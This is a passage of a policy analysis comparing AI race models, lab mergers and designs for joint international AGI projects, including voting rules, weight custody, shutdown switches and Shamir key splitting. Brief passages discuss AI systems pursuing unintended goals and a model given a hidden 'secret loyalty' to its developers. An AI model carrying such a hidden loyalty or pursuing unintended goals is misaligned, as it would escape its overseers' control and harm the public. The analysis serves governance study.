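When B and C merge and almost catch up with A, the risk doubles. A merger might also make the teams less hostile, but enmity would have to fall from 0.5 to about 0.17 to keep A's safety at 0.6. If the merger put B and C far ahead of A, the risk would return to its original level.

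The three leading American companies are nearly level, so merging two of them would leave the third close behind and barely improve safety. If all three merged, their nearest rivals would be Chinese developers, who are months behind. In this model, a middle-power laboratory would affect the leader's safety only if it became the closest rival or took the lead, and EFAI's budget makes either unlikely.

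### Fewer teams and less information

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They draw each team's capability at random from the same range, so the average gap between the top two of n teams is µ/(n + 1). With fewer teams, the gap is larger on average, and the leader can be safer and still win. This is consistent with the example of B and C, because removing a team at random does not make another team stronger.

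The table applies their formulas with µ = 1 and enmity of 0.5.

| Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 63% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Having fewer teams raises the risk in an exceptional case, when capability matters much more than cutting corners and teams know only their own capability. With µ = 4, the risk is 4.7% for two teams and 4.0% for five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to beat four others than to beat one.

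Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information can increase the risk. Teams are safest when nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, because a team that might already be ahead has little reason to take risks. If teams do know their own capabilities, the effect of also knowing their rivals' depends on enmity. It lowers the risk in the table, but with enmity of 1 and µ = 2, two teams face a 42% risk if they know each other's capabilities and 33% if each knows only its own. A joint project that publishes its progress could thus make a hostile rival more reckless, though secrecy would make it harder for the two sides to trust each other.

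### When a small lead does not decide the race

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, allowed for luck. They used a number m, called decisiveness, to describe how much a lead matters. A state with a lead of 0.1 after subtracting its safety wins 62% of the time if m is 5, and 99% if m is 50.

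Races are usually more dangerous when m is high, because cutting corners is then more likely to win the race. If capabilities are published, states that learn they are far apart compete less, but states that learn they are close cut their precautions sharply. In one set of examples with high enmity, publishing capabilities was safer when m was below about 6, and keeping them private was safer above that.

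The history of nuclear research loosely fits this pattern. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that scientists published important results on fission while a bomb still seemed uncertain, then stopped publishing as success became more likely. They also contrast the space race, in which Sputnik showed that the two rivals were closely matched, with South Africa's secret nuclear programme, which did not provoke a race. They chose these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weak evidence that it is correct.

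Anthropic's record in November lasted eight days, which suggests that a small lead in AI is not yet decisive. If so, more openness about capabilities should make the race safer. This could change if AI began to improve itself quickly.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also considered races in which the loser's work, as well as the winner's, can cause a disaster. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because its own precautions prevent only part of the danger. A joint project would reduce this problem if it replaced separate projects, but not if it only added one more developer. The researchers also found that if democracies care more than autocracies about avoiding disasters, a democracy chooses less safety when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

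*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), cited by Emery-Xu and colleagues, finds that a larger lead reduces the danger when rivals are not very hostile but increases it when they are. Moderately hostile countries that fall behind wait until they have caught up before using a risky technology, whereas very hostile ones may use it sooner. A merger that greatly increased the American lead could therefore be safer if the main rival were a cautious China than if it were a desperate one.

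Experiments support the idea that falling behind makes people take risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind explained unsafe play better than their general attitude to risk did. In a similar game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a safe move advances a company by 1 step and an unsafe move by 1.5. A race lasts nine rounds on average, so a company that always plays unsafely gets about 4.5 steps further than one that never does. Unsafe play in this game mainly endangers the player who chooses it, whereas an AI disaster could also harm rivals and the public.

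### Two, three or four laboratories

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) gives the most detailed estimates of how the number of developers affects risk. It models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory decides how much of its compute to use to make its models more capable. Using more speeds up progress, which improves the laboratory's chance of winning a commercial prize but gives researchers less time to learn how to keep the models under control. A catastrophe at any laboratory destroys the value of every laboratory.

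With N laboratories, each accepts another month of delay only if this reduces the accumulated danger by at least

Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much arriving early improves the chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with N because each laboratory counts only its own share of the danger its speed adds. The second term grows with N because there are more rivals to take the prize from. A single laboratory has no rivals, so its threshold is just r.

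| Laboratories | Reduction in danger needed to accept a month's delay | Length of the period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or several under a common rule | 0.25% | 69 months | 6% |
| 2 | 5.0% | 28 months | 53% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 | 10.6% | 15 months | 81% |

Gan's first row describes laboratories under a common rule, and the formula implies that one merged laboratory would choose the same speed. The percentages are illustrations, not forecasts. Gan took the 75% for three laboratories from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the other parameters to match it. Comparing the rows is more informative than any single number, but the comparison also depends on those parameters.

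The 69-month period is particularly unrealistic because a merged American project would have to take 51 months longer than three racing companies, while Chinese developers are only months behind. Gan's model omits foreign rivals. If a common rule could delay the result by at most 12 months, the probability of catastrophe would be 47%, and even that delay is longer than the current American lead.

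The laboratories in Gan's model could also get the full benefit of merging by publishing all their discoveries immediately. None could then get ahead, and each would have reason to consider the whole danger. Companies that pooled all their research but sold separate products would have similar incentives, as long as none kept a private project. But a delay before publication would bring back part of the race, and complete openness would also help foreign rivals.

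Safety requirements achieve less when they don't limit speed. If every laboratory had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%. The three laboratories would respond by raising the share for capability research from 50% to 75%, leaving less for customers. Gan makes the same criticism of the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and three other companies signed on 29 September 2026. The accord provides for safety controls and audits, but it has no penalties and does not limit how fast the companies develop AI.

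Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, also found that dividing an industry among more companies shifts resources from safety to speed. Above a certain number of companies, they race even though each expects to lose more from AGI than it gains. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this increases the risk depends on whether the industry is above or below that number. A merger reduces the number of companies and gives the remaining ones more resources, so its overall effect can vary. The economists conclude that consolidation improves welfare "in some environments".

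### Could rivals pause without merging?

Two countries might slow down without sharing a project if both feared losing control of AI. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that each choose whether to race towards superintelligence, with a 15% risk of catastrophe if they win, or to pause and remove that risk. C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the benefit of a safe win. The table applies the paper's formulas to a winner-takes-all race in which the states are fairly sure that superintelligence is possible.

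| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Level with its rival | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| Ahead by 0.2 | Always | C above 1.4 |
| Behind by 0.2 | C above 3.6 | C above 16.4 |

If a catastrophe is three times as bad as a safe win is good, two evenly matched states can both pause, provided each trusts the other to do the same. If one state is ahead by 0.2, it pauses but the other races. The trailing state hopes to win by going faster, and the leader's caution improves its chances. Roussel and colleagues call this situation "Subversion".

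A merger that widens the lead could therefore break up a mutual pause. The result would still be safer than a race between evenly matched states, but worse than a pause by both, which carries no risk in this model. The risk of catastrophe would be about 6%, compared with 15% if both raced, because the state that is behind would probably lose. A pause is easier when the stakes are lower or when there is more doubt about whether superintelligence is possible. If that uncertainty doubles, evenly matched states need a C of only 0.8 to pause together.

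Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are becoming more worried about losing control of AI, which would make a moratorium more likely. Much of their evidence comes from open letters, opinion polls and summits from 2023 and 2024. It shows that concern spread, but not that any government values avoiding a catastrophe three times as much as winning. The model also assumes that each state decides only once and cannot change its mind, and it doesn't include inspections.

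A leader could instead share knowledge with a rival in exchange for restraint. *The IAEA Solution* analyses a pact in which the lagging country gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries. When the rewards of winning are high, the pact works only for some sizes of the gap between the two countries. The pact resembles a partial joint project, but the leader keeps its most dangerous research to itself.

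Countries could also limit how much compute anyone uses for training. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) recommends setting the limit for a fixed initial period while a new organisation decides what evidence of safety would justify raising it. Members could leave in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is roughly the shortest time anyone has taken to build a frontier data centre. That would give members some time to respond if an outsider began to catch up. Unlike a merger, such an agreement would leave each country with its own researchers and computers, making it easier both to join and to break.

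### How much time would one project gain?

In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024), Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson expect a merger into a single project to reduce racing between American companies, but perhaps not by much. Government rules could slow the companies down even without a merger, and teams inside a single project could still compete. Companies also sometimes compete to appear more responsible, by publishing safety research or exposing faults in one another's models.

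A merged project would have more time to be careful. No leading American company can pause development for long without falling behind its competitors. A project that combined them all could in principle spend most of the country's three-to-seven-month lead over China testing its models and studying how to control them. That would allow a few short pauses, but probably not years of research.

A merged project could extend its lead by pooling compute and avoiding duplicate experiments. Hadshar and Davidson note that this faster progress can leave more time for safety later. But dangerous systems would also arrive sooner, and nothing would force the project to spend its extra time on safety. If politicians had created it to beat China, they might find it harder to stop at the crucial moment. China might also respond by merging its own developers, which could leave the lead unchanged.

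One reader argued in the online discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?* that a single project would greatly slow AI development, and that this was the best reason to want one. Others disagreed about the historical evidence. The Manhattan Project was centralised and fast. Research on nuclear fusion slowed after governments concentrated their money on a few large machines, but one participant thought that the necessary materials and electronics didn't exist yet. A co-author replied that slow decisions were generally undesirable, because the people running the project would need to be competent to make AI safe. A project as slow as the ITER fusion project might take months to approve either a training run or a repair.

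### More chances to fail or to succeed

The same discussion included an objection that does not depend on racing. Each project that builds AGI might produce a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend. If each has an independent 5% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one such system is 5% with one project, 14% with three and 26% with six. If one dangerous system is enough to cause a disaster, fewer projects are safer even without a race.

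If the projects use similar methods, they would tend to succeed or fail together, so these numbers would overstate the difference. More projects also mean more attempts to solve the problem. One author argued that a single responsible laboratory could help everyone by finding a reliable way to control AI, or by proving that common training methods are dangerous. Well-behaved AI systems might also help to contain a badly behaved one, but a single project might have no independent system to do this.

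The critic answered that companies would be reluctant to give valuable methods to competitors, and that attacking is often easier than defending. The author accepted that one bad system might matter more than one good one when AI can design weapons capable of destroying civilisation. They therefore disagree partly about timing. Having several projects is more useful while researchers are still learning what works, and more dangerous once any of them could cause irreversible harm.

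### Protecting the weights

A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, and the government would have a strong reason to protect it. A participant in the discussion gave an example in which a spy has a 50% chance of stealing the weights from one central project. With three separate companies, the spy has to divide its effort and has only a 33% chance against each. The chance of at least one theft is still

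1 − 0.67³ ≈ 70%.

For three companies together to be as secure as the central project, the chance of theft at each could be no more than about 21%, assuming the attempts are independent. If the companies all use the same vulnerable software, one flaw could expose all of them, and a single project would have less of an advantage.

A central project would also attract more spies, because it would have the best model and its creation would show foreign governments how important the United States considered AI. Hadshar and Davidson add that it might be larger than the companies it replaced. In one example, three companies with 100 employees each become a national project with 1,000. More people would then have access to secrets or to the buildings that hold them, and one successful theft would expose all of the project's secrets.

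They think the American government could provide or require strong security at several companies instead of merging them. One of them thought that two to five projects could reach a standard meant to resist capable states. If so, a merger would add little security. The case for merging would be much stronger if the government could properly protect only one site. An international project, with staff from several countries, might be harder to protect than either a single American project or several.

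### Concentration of power

Hadshar and Davidson of Forethought think a single Western project is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, although they call this conclusion very uncertain. The project would have more resources than any one company has now, and no domestic competitor would have the expertise and motive to expose its misconduct. It would also have less reason to sell its best models cheaply, or at all, which would leave everyone else with weaker tools to compete, investigate or resist.

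In the worst case, the people in charge of a central project could use its AI to seize control of the government. One way would be to give the AI a secret loyalty, a hidden tendency to serve its developers' interests instead of the public's. If there were several projects, more outsiders would be able to detect such a loyalty. A central project would also work more closely with the president's administration, leaving fewer independent institutions to object.

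If AI progress were fast enough, the problem could extend beyond one country. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice. *AI centralization and the One Ring* makes a deliberately one-sided case for worrying about this, but also acknowledges that a single project may be the best available option if scattered developers cannot agree on high safety standards.

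Supporters of a merger could reply that a few companies already hold most of the power, but Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, objects to that arrangement too. Konwinski takes the dangers of advanced AI seriously but fears that a handful of companies will decide who may work on it, and recommends a well-funded research commons. *All Watched Over* (2026), written after its author discussed AGI with OpenAI's Sam Altman, argues that developers must distribute power from the start, because a centralised project may never give up its power.

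A central project could reduce these dangers by letting many companies adapt and sell its models, publishing its safety assessments, and accepting legal limits on lobbying or buying media companies. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that such rules would hold once the project became very powerful. A company that refuses to sell its best model loses customers to a competitor, but a monopoly that breaks its own rules may face no such penalty.

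Their conclusion depends partly on how dangerous they think AI is. They put the chance of catastrophe from AI that pursues the wrong goals below 10%. Someone who thought it was 50% might accept a serious risk of dictatorship in return for even a moderate improvement in safety. They also list ways they could be wrong, such as overestimating the government's ability to regulate several companies or China's ability to respond.

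### An international project and its alternatives

William MacAskill is more favourable to a single project if several democracies oversee it. In *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (Forethought, 2026), he compares such a project with three alternatives.

| Alternative | Advantages of the international project | Disadvantages of the international project |
|---|---|---|
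| US government project | Limits the power of one country, is more legitimate, may have a larger lead | Slower decisions, secrets may be harder to keep |
| Private companies under regulation | Less racing, more time for safety, perhaps better security | More concentrated power, less innovation |
| Global project led by the UN | Easier to create, fewer concessions to authoritarian states, no deadlock in the Security Council | Less legitimate, less likely to include China |

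MacAskill tentatively prefers the international project to all three. He wants its members to ban frontier training elsewhere for at least a short time, so that the project could slow down when AI began to improve very quickly. He thinks even pauses of a few months could be extremely valuable. He also thinks a coalition would be less likely than a single democracy to become a dictatorship, because each member would demand protection against the others. The voting rules would have to make that protection effective.

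MacAskill's argument contradicts Hadshar and Davidson's view less than it may seem. They compare one Western project with several competing companies, while much of his argument is about preventing the United States from controlling AGI alone. If several regulated companies are a realistic option, his proposal would concentrate power more, which MacAskill lists as a disadvantage in his table and names as one of his main hesitations. But if the United States is going to create a national project anyway, adding other democracies would spread power more widely.

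His plan would also make AI advance faster at first. He suggests training runs three or ten times larger than otherwise, to give the project a decisive lead. He would accept reaching AGI sooner in return for more control over the later stages. The plan would increase the danger if the members hurried to build AGI and then could not agree to pause. Governments might also refuse to pay for an even larger training run, since he expects the largest one to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade.

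### Projects between one and many

Hadshar and Davidson suggest a central project that would do only pre-training and safety testing, then share models nearly as good as its best with several companies. The companies would finish the models and compete for customers. This would keep some of the safety benefits of a merger and give more people access to advanced AI. But the central project would still have the most capable model before anyone else, so outsiders would need a way to check that it was not itself using that model.

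Another option is to keep two or three projects. After the original essay, one of its authors became more worried about racing and wrote that two projects were probably better than either one or six. In Gan's model, however, two racing projects have a 53% probability of causing a catastrophe, although the model leaves out the misuse of power that a second project might prevent. If both projects followed a common rule on speed, they would be as safe in that model as a single project, and neither would have a monopoly.

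Somebody would have to enforce the common rule. One critic of Hadshar and Davidson argued that an authority that can decide who may train which model, and when, is already a form of centralisation. The reply was that a regulator can stop a project without being able to run its AI. That distinction would be much less reassuring if the same government regulated the projects and had privileged access to their models.

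## Who would control a jointly built system?

A country's votes in a joint AI project give it little control if another member can seize the computers and run the model without it. Proposals for joint projects address this danger in different ways. The 2023 proposal for MAGIC, the multinational AGI consortium, would put all advanced AI development in one guarded building. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, proposes a US-led partnership in which the American government would make the decisions. William MacAskill's "Intelsat for AGI", published by Forethought in January 2026, would give the United States most of the votes but let its partners block some decisions.

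### From a world monopoly to an American-led project

MAGIC has the strictest rules. In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) proposed that member countries ban everyone else from training a model with more than a set amount of compute. They suggested a limit of 10²⁴ operations, which they expected to lower as algorithms improved. Cloud companies would enforce the ban, and members would stop selling AI chips to countries that refused to sign. EFAI, a European laboratory too small to reach the frontier, plans to use about 140 times the limit each year, so MAGIC would have outlawed it too.

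MAGIC's scientists would work in separate groups on computers with no internet connection, in a neutral country such as Singapore. Any country could join and share the benefits, beginning with medical and scientific discoveries, but few members would have access to the most advanced research. Hausenloy and colleagues do not address whether the plan is politically feasible. They also propose no voting rules, so it is unclear who would decide whether a model was safe to release.

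Belfield takes the F-35 fighter programme as a model. The United States leads that programme, and its allies get technology, contracts and aircraft according to how much they pay. In the AI version, the United States would consult allies and companies but make the final decisions, because it would not risk losing a vote. Allies could withdraw if they objected. The United States could also expel an ally, as it did in 2019 when it removed Turkey from the F-35 programme for buying a Russian air-defence system, even though Turkish companies made more than 900 of the aircraft's parts.

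Belfield would not ban development outside the project, but manufacturers would sell the newest chips to the project first, and perhaps eventually only to the project. After using those chips to train a frontier model and moving on to the next generation, the project would sell or transfer them to licensed organisations. Companies unable to buy the newest chips would be in much the same position as if they were banned from using them.

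| | MAGIC | Allied partnership | Intelsat for AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | Any country that signs | The United States, democratic allies and companies | Nine founders, others by buying shares |
| China | Could help to lead it | Excluded | Invited, but not as a founder |
| Development outside | Illegal above a compute limit | Legal, but short of new chips | Members need approval above a compute limit |
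| Ownership | Unspecified, benefits shared | Negotiated between states and companies | The project owns the models, members own shares |
| Custody of weights | One isolated site | A US site, perhaps with licensed copies abroad | Encrypted, with pieces held by the founders |
| Decisions | Unspecified | US government | Weighted votes |
| Non-members | No AI chips | Undecided | Income and limited access if they don't train frontier models |
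| Exit | No rule | Allowed | No rule |

### How Intelsat for AGI divides the votes

Under MacAskill's proposal, the founding members would be the Five Eyes countries and four countries with essential chip industries: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but it could only join later, because MacAskill wants to make membership easier for China to accept. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to develop the AI.

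The United States would get 52% of the shares, and the other eight founders would split 15%. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", mainly non-members that do not train frontier models without permission. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to pay for successive training runs. Voting power would be proportional to shares, but companies that buy shares would receive only income.

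Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, so the United States can make them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six out of nine. They include:

- choosing the company that develops the AI
- setting limits on the AI's values, for example to prevent loyalty to one country or person
- deploying a model or releasing its weights
- excluding an applicant, or deciding whether a non-member is in good standing
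- enforcing or amending the treaty.

The United States therefore needs the support of five other founders for a major decision, and any four of the others can block it. The four chip countries could do so without help from Britain or the other Five Eyes members. But the partners hold at most 48% of the votes, so they could not force a decision the United States opposed, such as a pause in training.

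Five founders may not bring enough votes. Suppose that the eight smaller founders have equal shares of 1.875% and that countries buy everything for sale. The United States and five partners then have

52 + (5 × 1.875) ≈ 61.4%,

which is 5.3 points short of two-thirds. All nine founders together have 67%, barely enough, so they would have to be unanimous or find support elsewhere.

The result is very different if companies buy the whole 23%. Only 77 points then carry votes, and the American share of them is

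52 / 77 ≈ 67.5%.

The United States would pass the two-thirds test alone if companies bought at least 22 of the 23 points, and only the founders' test would restrain it. Even if companies eventually bought fewer, the United States would pass alone before any of these shares were sold, provided unsold shares don't vote. American power would then be greatest at the start, when the project chooses its developer and sets limits on the AI's values.

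| Shares that vote | United States | United States and five equal founders | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 52.0% | 61.4% | 67.0% |
| All except the 23% for sale | 67.5% | 79.7% | 87.0% |
| Founders' shares only | 77.6% | 91.6% | 100% |

The last row is possible because it is unclear whether the 10% carries votes. MacAskill ties votes to shares, but lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and countries in good standing may not be members.

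### A clause missing from the draft treaty

The plain-English draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note omits the founders' test and requires only two-thirds of the votes for major decisions. With 67.5% of the votes, the United States could choose the developer, release the weights and amend the treaty without any ally's support. This looks like an oversight in a note that MacAskill presents as unfinished, and adding one sentence would correct it. Negotiators could also count the companies' shares and unsold shares in the total, which would keep the American share at 52%.

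The list of major decisions covers when to deploy a model, but it isn't clear whether this includes using one inside the project. A model that speeds up AI research could give its operators a large advantage months before any release. The draft requires two-thirds of the votes for a responsible scaling policy, a set of rules on the precautions needed as AI becomes more capable. Partners could ask for that policy to cover internal use.

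### Outsiders and members that want to leave

MacAskill wants non-members to gain from the project so that they have less reason to steal its models or race against it. Half of their 10% would be divided equally among countries and half in proportion to population. If every country qualified, India, the most populous non-member, would receive about 0.9%. A board seat requires more than 1% of the investment, so even India would have little say. Non-members in good standing could also buy access to some models and trade in AI products, and members would promise not to use AI to violate their sovereignty. Non-members not in good standing would lose all AI-related trade.

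Members would need approval for training runs above 10²⁷ operations, a limit a thousand times higher than MAGIC's. Judging by its cost, the leading run of 2026 probably used about 5.6 × 10²⁶ operations, so it would not have needed approval. The project could change the limit as AI improves.

The draft treaty has no exit clause. A country that left and trained a large model without permission could lose its good standing, and it would no longer have a member's right to buy frontier chips. Leaving Belfield's partnership would be simpler, but the computers would stay in the United States.

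MacAskill intends the arrangement to be temporary, with permanent terms due within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever is earlier. By then the smaller founders may have lost much of their bargaining power, and the United States could block any new terms it disliked.

### Can physical safeguards stop a seizure?

MacAskill does not expect votes to stop a government determined to take control. Half of the project's data centres would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The leaders of all the founding countries would have access to switches that could shut the data centres down. The project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them so that decrypting them would require six founders to agree. The draft treaty includes the division of data centres but not the switches or the encryption.

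| Safeguard | If the host government seizes the computers | If it has already copied the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Data centres in several countries | Partners keep the others | Partners can still run their own copies |
| Shutdown switches | Work if the signal arrives and the chips obey | Cannot affect computers outside the project |
| Divided keys | Protect stored weights, not a running model | Useless |

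If the United States seized its half of the project's data centres, it would lose access to the other half, a loss equal to about nine months of growth in computing capacity at the current rate. It could replace much of that capacity by taking over commercial data centres. Splitting the data centres would be more valuable to the partners, who would keep enough computers to run the model themselves.

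Spreading out the computers also makes them harder to use and protect. Belfield prefers a single cluster in the United States and cites an experiment in which a small model trained 1.7 to 2.3 times more slowly across separate sites. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a set of requirements for the highest level of protection, requires each group of machines with direct access to the weights to be in one building. It bans direct network links between these groups, and large transfers must use encrypted physical media. A project that followed these rules could have data centres in nine countries but would struggle to train one model across them.

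**Shutdown switches.** Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* examines a similar safeguard in Plan A, a proposed agreement between the United States and China to slow AI down. Each country would put nearly all its data centres in a third country where its rival could destroy them, so the American ones might be in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also stop working unless the rival kept sending encrypted "continue" messages. This is safer than an ordinary switch, which a government could disable by cutting the cables that carry the stop signal, because cutting the cables would also block the "continue" messages and so stop the chips.

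Either kind of shutdown could still fail if the cheating country secretly disabled the mechanism in its chips, sent troops to defend the buildings, or copied the weights out before its rival noticed. Forethought suggests keeping a country's armed forces away from its data centres abroad. That would be difficult in MacAskill's project, because Japan, Germany, South Korea and Britain all host American bases.

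Partners might also refuse to use the switches. Shutting down the data centres would destroy their own investment and interrupt services their citizens relied on, without recovering any stolen weights. Forethought considers this the most worrying weakness of Plan A. It suggests letting highly reliable AI systems destroy the data centres automatically. This would remove the hesitation, but a person would no longer have the chance to notice a false alarm.

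The risk of an unintended shutdown depends on how many founders it takes to operate the switch. If any one of nine governments could shut everything down, and each had an independent 1% chance per year of doing so by mistake or after being hacked, the annual risk would be 1 − 0.99⁹, or about 8.6%. Requiring several governments to agree would reduce that risk but give the host more time to act. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, a footnoted version of the note, MacAskill accepts that the United States plausibly would not tolerate the switches. Alternatively, each founder could own some of the chips and be able to destroy only those.

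**Divided keys.** MacAskill suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a way to split a key so that a chosen number of holders can rebuild it and a smaller number learn nothing. In a simple version for two holders, the key is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the key is 7, the line might be y = 7 + 3x, and the project could give its members the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points reveal the line and therefore the key. One point alone could belong to a line with any key. For six holders, the project would use a curve of the form

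y = key + a₁x + a₂x² + a₃x³ + a₄x⁴ + a₅x⁵,

which takes six points to determine.

The keys give the United States no special position. It would need five partners to unlock the weights. Six of the other eight could also unlock them without it and run the model on their own computers, regardless of how the vote went. The United States could therefore be more constrained than its 52% of the votes suggests.

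The protection largely disappears once the model is running, because the chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. A government that controls the building could then try to read the weights from the machines. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes two possible defences. Engineers could encrypt the weights so that only particular chips in sealed enclosures can decrypt them. They could also divide the model between countries, with a small but essential part in one data centre and the rest in another. A host could then seize only an incomplete model, though it might be able to train a replacement for a small missing part. The sites would also have to exchange data constantly, which would slow the model down and conflict with keeping each site strictly isolated.

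*AI Security Priorities* (2026) describes protecting model weights from the strongest adversaries as one of the hardest problems in AI security. It proposes holding the weights in special hardware, which could also let countries share custody of them. Another option is for chips to lock a model's weights during training until an international body issues a key. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) presents this as a way to delay release, since it would not stop people inside the project from misusing the model.

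Divided keys also do little for a partner that wants to use the model rather than block others from using it. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) notes that a country with its own copy of the weights also needs the capacity to run them. One piece of a key provides neither the copy nor the capacity. If the United States repeated its June 2026 restrictions, a founder would lose access to American machines and need five other founders to help unlock the model elsewhere. Belfield's alternative of licensed copies would let that founder's hospitals keep using the model, but each copy would be another target for thieves.

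### What would the United States gain?

The simplest reason for the United States to join is to share the cost. MacAskill estimates the cost of the largest training run at $1 trillion. If the paying shareholders covered the 10% reserved for other countries in proportion to their own shares, the United States would pay 52/90 of the total, or $578 billion. If the smaller founders contributed equally, each would pay about $21 billion. This is roughly 8% of New Zealand's annual economic output, so in practice their shares would have to differ.

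The saving depends on the joint project being no more ambitious than an American one. The smaller of the cost increases that MacAskill suggests is threefold, which would raise the American contribution to about $1.7 trillion, far more than the United States would pay for an ordinary run by itself. It would be paying for a larger lead, with its partners' help.

A joint project would also gain researchers and chips. Foreign scientists might not want to help the United States build AGI if their own countries would have no control over it, and some American scientists might not want to work on a purely national project either. Partners could give the project priority for advanced chips, help chip manufacturers expand, and refuse to supply countries outside the agreement.

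Partners could threaten to withhold the same things. MacAskill also lists possible threats to close their markets to American AI, ban their citizens from working on it, sell chipmaking equipment to China and start an "Airbus for AGI". The most extreme are cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war. He suggests that the other countries form a coalition before they approach Washington, since each would have less leverage alone.

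Belfield is more doubtful about these threats. Allies could in principle combine Dutch and East Asian chip industries with British and Canadian researchers and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia. But Japan, South Korea and Taiwan depend on the United States for defence against China, and Belfield doubts that Britain or France could take over that role. A boycott would also slow the American project relative to China's, which most of these countries would not want. Taiwan's position is particularly awkward in MacAskill's plan, because a complete chip boycott would need Taiwan's help, but Taiwan would not be a founder.

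MacAskill replies that the threats might not need to be very credible, because the United States would keep control of most decisions. But US control makes the offer less attractive to partners. Partners who insist on shutdown switches and a reliable veto are asking for much more, and need stronger threats to get it.

Much would depend on what American leaders expected from AI. If they thought of it as another technology like electricity, they would mainly care about sharing the cost. If they believed AI was about to start improving itself extremely quickly, they might make larger concessions, and frightened allies might make more serious threats. MacAskill thinks an agreement is more likely if leaders expect this rapid self-improvement, but that they are more likely to see AI as another technology like electricity.

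### Why critics find an agreement implausible

The terms that make an agreement worthwhile for one side can make it unacceptable to the other. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman argues that Plan A would attract China by letting it catch up and would probably lose American support for the same reason. The conflict is milder between allies, who do not expect to fight each other, but it still exists. A German veto, for example, is useful to Germany only if it can stop something the United States wants to do.

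American politics in 2026 makes shared control look unlikely. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's claim that the United States leads "China, and all others" in AI and will continue to do so. A president who wants to stay ahead of allies as well has little reason to give them part of a key. A treaty would also need the support of two-thirds of the Senate. Even then, a later Congress could pass a law that conflicted with it, as the McMahon Act conflicted with Roosevelt's promises to Britain.

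Supporters have similar doubts. Belfield ranks the allied partnership against private and national projects on seven criteria, placing it first on five (including safety and legitimacy), second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are personal judgements, but Belfield is arguing for the partnership. Plan A's creators put the chance of that agreement or something like it at 5–20%, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

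*Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* argues for opening AI development to investors around the world, within a framework set by the host government. This may be more practical than a project like CERN or Intelsat, especially if AGI is close, because it needs fewer new institutions. But it would give other countries less control, since shareholders can receive profits without having the power to stop a training run.

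MacAskill has become more hesitant about an international project since first writing the plan. In *My favourite version of an international AGI project*, he gives more weight to the possibility that AI improving its own software will have a fairly muted effect, and that ordinary commercial incentives will make AI safe. He still thinks a detailed design is worth having in case an unexpected event suddenly changes political opinion. Governments might then have only weeks to negotiate and could copy much of an existing draft, including its two-thirds voting threshold.
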